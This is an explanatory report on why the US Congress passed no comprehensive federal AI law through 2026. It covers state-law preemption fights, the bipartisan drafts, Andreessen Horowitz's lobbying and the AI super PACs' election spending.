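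Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that an executive order "can't block states". Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that only Congress can preempt state laws. The administration could sue states or withhold grants, but it needed Congress to override their laws outright.

The issue also divided the parties on narrower bills. That month a House subcommittee approved 18 bills on children's online safety, many with support from both parties. One would stop chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists. But it approved the broader Kids Online Safety Act by only 13 votes to 10, and many Democrats opposed the act because they thought it would override stronger state protections.

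### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published its own framework, in which it asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws. The framework was meant mostly to help the industry but kept some safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) said Congress was unlikely to enact it, partly because lawmakers were busy with the Iran war and government funding.

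The most detailed attempt at a compromise came on 4 June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, compared with ten in the House's moratorium. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks that address whether their models could pose a "catastrophic risk". They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

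Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan said a few days later that the text was open to changes. By September the draft had become a bill, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance.

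The most likely vehicle in the Senate was a bill that Thune was writing with Klobuchar, with Cruz also working on it. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024, so senators were still pursuing at least one of that year's proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a draft from Senate negotiators that went well beyond anything in the roadmap. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

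Cantwell, by then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, and wanted independent testing. She also published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Two other bipartisan bills competed for attention. One, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The other, from Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

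In September AI companies gave dire warnings about the national security risks of their own models, and Republican leaders disagreed about how to respond. Thune said guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Trump, whose White House had asked Congress for an AI law six months earlier, called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

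By the end of the month the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz, who had helped keep AI bills out of the previous lame-duck session, said he was frustrated by the delay.

Divisions among Democrats were also an obstacle. Some wanted to compromise and others wanted sweeping regulation, as the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described. A bill that preempted state laws risked losing Democrats, but many Republicans saw little point in a bill without preemption. This made it hard to reach 60 votes in the Senate, even with the majority leader as a sponsor.

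### After the midterms

As of early December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, when pending bills will lapse, as the committee bills did two years earlier.

AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, promised to advance bipartisan AI bills, create a joint House-Senate committee and give existing committees a stronger oversight role. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), his plan would require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. He also said the full Senate should consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the platform bill that died in 2022.

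Van Hollen was answering a letter that Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado senator, had sent to both candidates on 19 November. Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the next leader should have a plan from the first day. His requests included outside evaluation of AI systems. His own auditing bill, one of those that cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 and lapsed, had also dealt with outside evaluation. He suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. IAPP reported before the election that House Democrats were preparing their own select committee, with the power to issue subpoenas.

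In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. By Hickenlooper's count, the Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

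## What does Birnbaum's reporting say about the part lobbying played?

Birnbaum's most detailed reporting on AI lobbying is about Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm that manages $90 billion in assets. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), published by Bloomberg on 10 February 2026, describes how the firm gained unusual access to the White House and Republicans in Congress and used it against state AI laws. The article reveals little about the Senate roadmap or the bills of 2024, because the firm registered to lobby only in 2023 and concentrated at first on cryptocurrency and defense contracts.

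### Andreessen Horowitz in Washington

The article, which Bloomberg Law also carried, calls the firm "a hidden hand" in AI policy. According to current and former aides in the White House and Congress, top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly make the firm their "first outside call" when they consider a move that could affect tech companies' AI plans. They call Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist. A former White House official told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm could in effect veto almost any AI proposal. The article names none of these sources. Several describe the firm's access, but only one claims it has an effective veto.

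Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Trump listens to business leaders but that only the president has a veto over policy. McCune also said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. Neither addressed whom officials call first.

Later events cast some doubt on whether the firm had a veto. The news site Semafor reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that AI companies give the government 30 days to review their latest models before release. The reviews were voluntary, but the order is still surprising if a firm so opposed to regulation could stop nearly anything.

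Birnbaum's reporting is more specific about the defense bill. A senior Republican aide said McCune was the first person outside government Republicans consulted in late 2025, when they were considering using the bill to block state AI laws. He supported the idea and helped coordinate with David Sacks at the White House, Steve Scalise in the House and Ted Cruz in the Senate, but Congress left the provision out.

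Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws, and a person close to the White House said the firm had helped draft the order. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, summarizes Bloomberg's finding more cautiously, saying the firm helped influence its contents.

The order also echoes a legal argument the firm had promoted. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts have read Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states as limiting what states can do even where Congress has passed no law. The firm argued that this doctrine leaves states no right to regulate a national AI market. Birnbaum and Seddiq describe the argument as new, which makes it less likely that the White House arrived at it independently.

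The firm spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024 and far more than other venture-capital firms such as Sequoia. But Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. The firm's lobbying budget therefore can't be the main reason officials call McCune first.

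Personal connections probably matter more. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen gave $2.5 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and often speaks with him by phone, according to people close to the White House. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, used to be a partner at the firm, and Sacks frequently meets its government affairs team. Andreessen also holds private dinners with members of Congress, where he tends not to make direct requests. He spent most of a two-hour dinner with the Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Mike Lee discussing books and podcasts about AI, according to one person familiar with the dinner.

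### Start-ups and the $50 billion threshold

Andreessen Horowitz has taken a harder line than some much larger companies. Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal AI standards, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq's sources, while Andreessen Horowitz rejected proposals that would put significant new rules on AI development. Its position sometimes frustrated lobbyists for companies that were otherwise its allies.

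Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, defended its position by saying that big companies can make trade-offs because they have lawyers and compliance budgets, which a few people starting a company in a garage do not. The firm calls the companies it wants to protect "Little Tech".

Its staff had made the case at greater length the previous year. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that lawmakers who want to exempt start-ups should look at a company's revenue, not the money or computing power it used to train a model. If one developer does the first stage of training and another refines the result, it is hard to say what either spent on the finished model. A start-up can also raise and spend $100 million on training before it has sold much, but a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

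This is a reasonable argument for using revenue, but it doesn't settle where to set the limit. That question came up in New York, where Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, was sponsoring the RAISE Act. On *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores argued for safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protection at companies developing the most advanced models. He had already agreed that the strictest provisions should apply only to the largest companies. As the bill neared passage, he asked Andreessen Horowitz's policy team how to define small, medium and large developers.

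The firm suggested counting a developer as small if its annual revenue from AI products was no more than $50 billion. Bores told Birnbaum and Seddiq that this would leave out practically every company in the world.

The available figures support him. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the entire American AI market had about $41 billion in revenue in 2025, so even a company that made every sale would have counted as small. OpenAI and Anthropic would have avoided the strictest provisions. So would Google and Microsoft, because the test ignored their income from products such as search advertising and office software. By some measures the market passed $100 billion in 2026, but a company would still have needed about half of it to exceed the limit.

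Appenzeller and Perault had cited even higher thresholds as possible models, including $100 billion in revenue in a Texas proposal and $550 billion in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. They thought a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado was too low. But a threshold of $100 billion in total revenue would still cover Google and Microsoft, while one of $50 billion in AI revenue would have covered no company in 2025. The firm's suggested threshold would therefore have exempted the same large companies that, according to Ramaswamy, can afford to comply.

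Bores was not neutral, since he was defending his own bill and the firm had opposed him. But he was willing to exempt smaller companies, which narrows the dispute. Compliance costs are a good reason to exempt a start-up with a handful of employees, and a much lower threshold would have done that.

Critics also question how well the firm represents small companies. It holds stakes in OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and xAI, and has invested in 10 of the 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies, according to the data company PitchBook. It also makes money when large tech companies buy its start-ups, and it has not lobbied for antitrust action against the biggest tech companies. However, a venture-capital firm needs new companies to survive long enough to grow, so it can sincerely care about start-ups while also profiting from their success.

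After lobbying by the firm and other tech companies, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much weaker version of the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz had helped set up, spent more than $350,000 in the state opposing AI safety legislation. But the final law applies to large AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. That threshold is a hundredth of the one the firm suggested, and it counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI.

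In December 2025 the firm published a proposal for a federal law. Developers would have to disclose some information about their models, including how they protect children, but the government would mainly punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating those who build it. Two congressional aides involved in the work told Birnbaum and Seddiq that key Republicans were using the proposal as a starting point for legislation. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the firm's campaign against state laws, said the disclosures would cover only the most basic information. But the firm did not control the result. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June went well beyond its proposal by requiring safety frameworks and audits.

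### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders also put money into elections. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) named OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, among the other early backers. The network wanted light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

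Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, had put $50 million into the super PAC. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) attributed the same sum to a wider group that included Brockman. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the two founders had given $25 million. By November, election filings showed $25 million from each of them, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The $50 million figure was correct by the election, but in February it may have included money the founders had promised but not yet paid.

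OpenAI tried to distance itself from the group. On 1 June, it stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman's support was personal. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

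Public First, a network backed by Anthropic, opposed Leading the Future and wanted stronger safeguards. The two fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

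The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI models. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

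A super PAC can also influence legislators before it spends anything. In February Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone he spoke to was aware of the $100 million and the threat it posed. His account is plausible, but he opposed the firm and did not identify anyone who had changed a vote because of the money.

### How much do companies spend on AI lobbying?

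No single source gives a consistent total for AI lobbying from 2023 to 2026. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 a year earlier. Those figures count a person once for each client, and the 2023 figure represents 2,136 individuals. About 85 percent of the 3,410 worked for corporations or their trade groups, but only a fifth worked for the tech industry. Banks, hospitals and carmakers also lobbied on AI, for their own reasons.

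Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid outside lobbying firms nearly $300 million from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, including almost $130 million in 2025. The total is too low because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. But it can also be too high, because a firm that lobbies for a client on both AI and taxes doesn't have to report separate fees for each, and the search terms included robotics and self-driving cars.

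*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million in AI lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the fourth quarter. The two analyses evidently counted different things, so adding their totals together would be a mistake.

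Individual companies' filings are more precise, although they cover every issue a company lobbies on. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of the big tech companies. Spending rose, but so did the number of AI bills, and companies tend to hire more lobbyists when Congress threatens to regulate them.

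### Does lobbying explain the failure?

Birnbaum's 2022 investigation examined companies' efforts to stop two antitrust bills. In 2025 the industry wanted Congress to pass a measure, which failed twice. Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and most bills fail even without much spending against them. So when a bill that companies opposed fails, that is weak evidence that their lobbying defeated it.

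The first preemption attempt is a better test, because Republicans could have passed the moratorium on state AI laws without Democratic votes. Birnbaum and Seddiq attribute its defeat to Republican governors, influencers in Trump's political movement and a coalition of child-safety groups. Semafor's reporters also concluded that opposition within the Republican Party defeated it. The governors and child-safety groups lobbied too, and they had more influence than the industry over the senators whose votes mattered.

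The second attempt suggests that the firm had the most influence with the White House. McCune's help was not enough to get preemption into the defense bill, which needed agreement from committees and both parties. The executive order needed only Trump's approval, and his advisers already agreed with the firm and took its calls. Even so, it is hard to know how much the firm affected the order, since Trump wanted to stop state AI laws and might have signed a similar one without its advice.

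Lobbying may also have made a compromise harder. A bill that combined preemption with serious federal standards had some chance of winning votes from both parties, but Andreessen Horowitz opposed significant new rules on developers even when Microsoft and Amazon were ready to negotiate. The firm's opposition is probably the article's most important finding about why no federal law passed. However, the finding rests on unnamed sources, and the article doesn't identify a particular deal that the firm prevented.

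By the summer of 2026, party politics and the calendar were enough to make a law unlikely. When Semafor asked Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats wanted to wait until after the midterms, when they might have more control over the bill, and Republican populists such as Josh Hawley didn't want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, had told Bloomberg Government in March that lawmakers had less appetite in an election year for sweeping legislation that might help the other party.

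The industry was no longer united against regulation either. By that June, two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for federal rules, but Congress still didn't pass any. Altman was visiting congressional leaders to promote a plan that included mandatory reviews of AI models. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state measures, including an Illinois law that Anthropic also supported.
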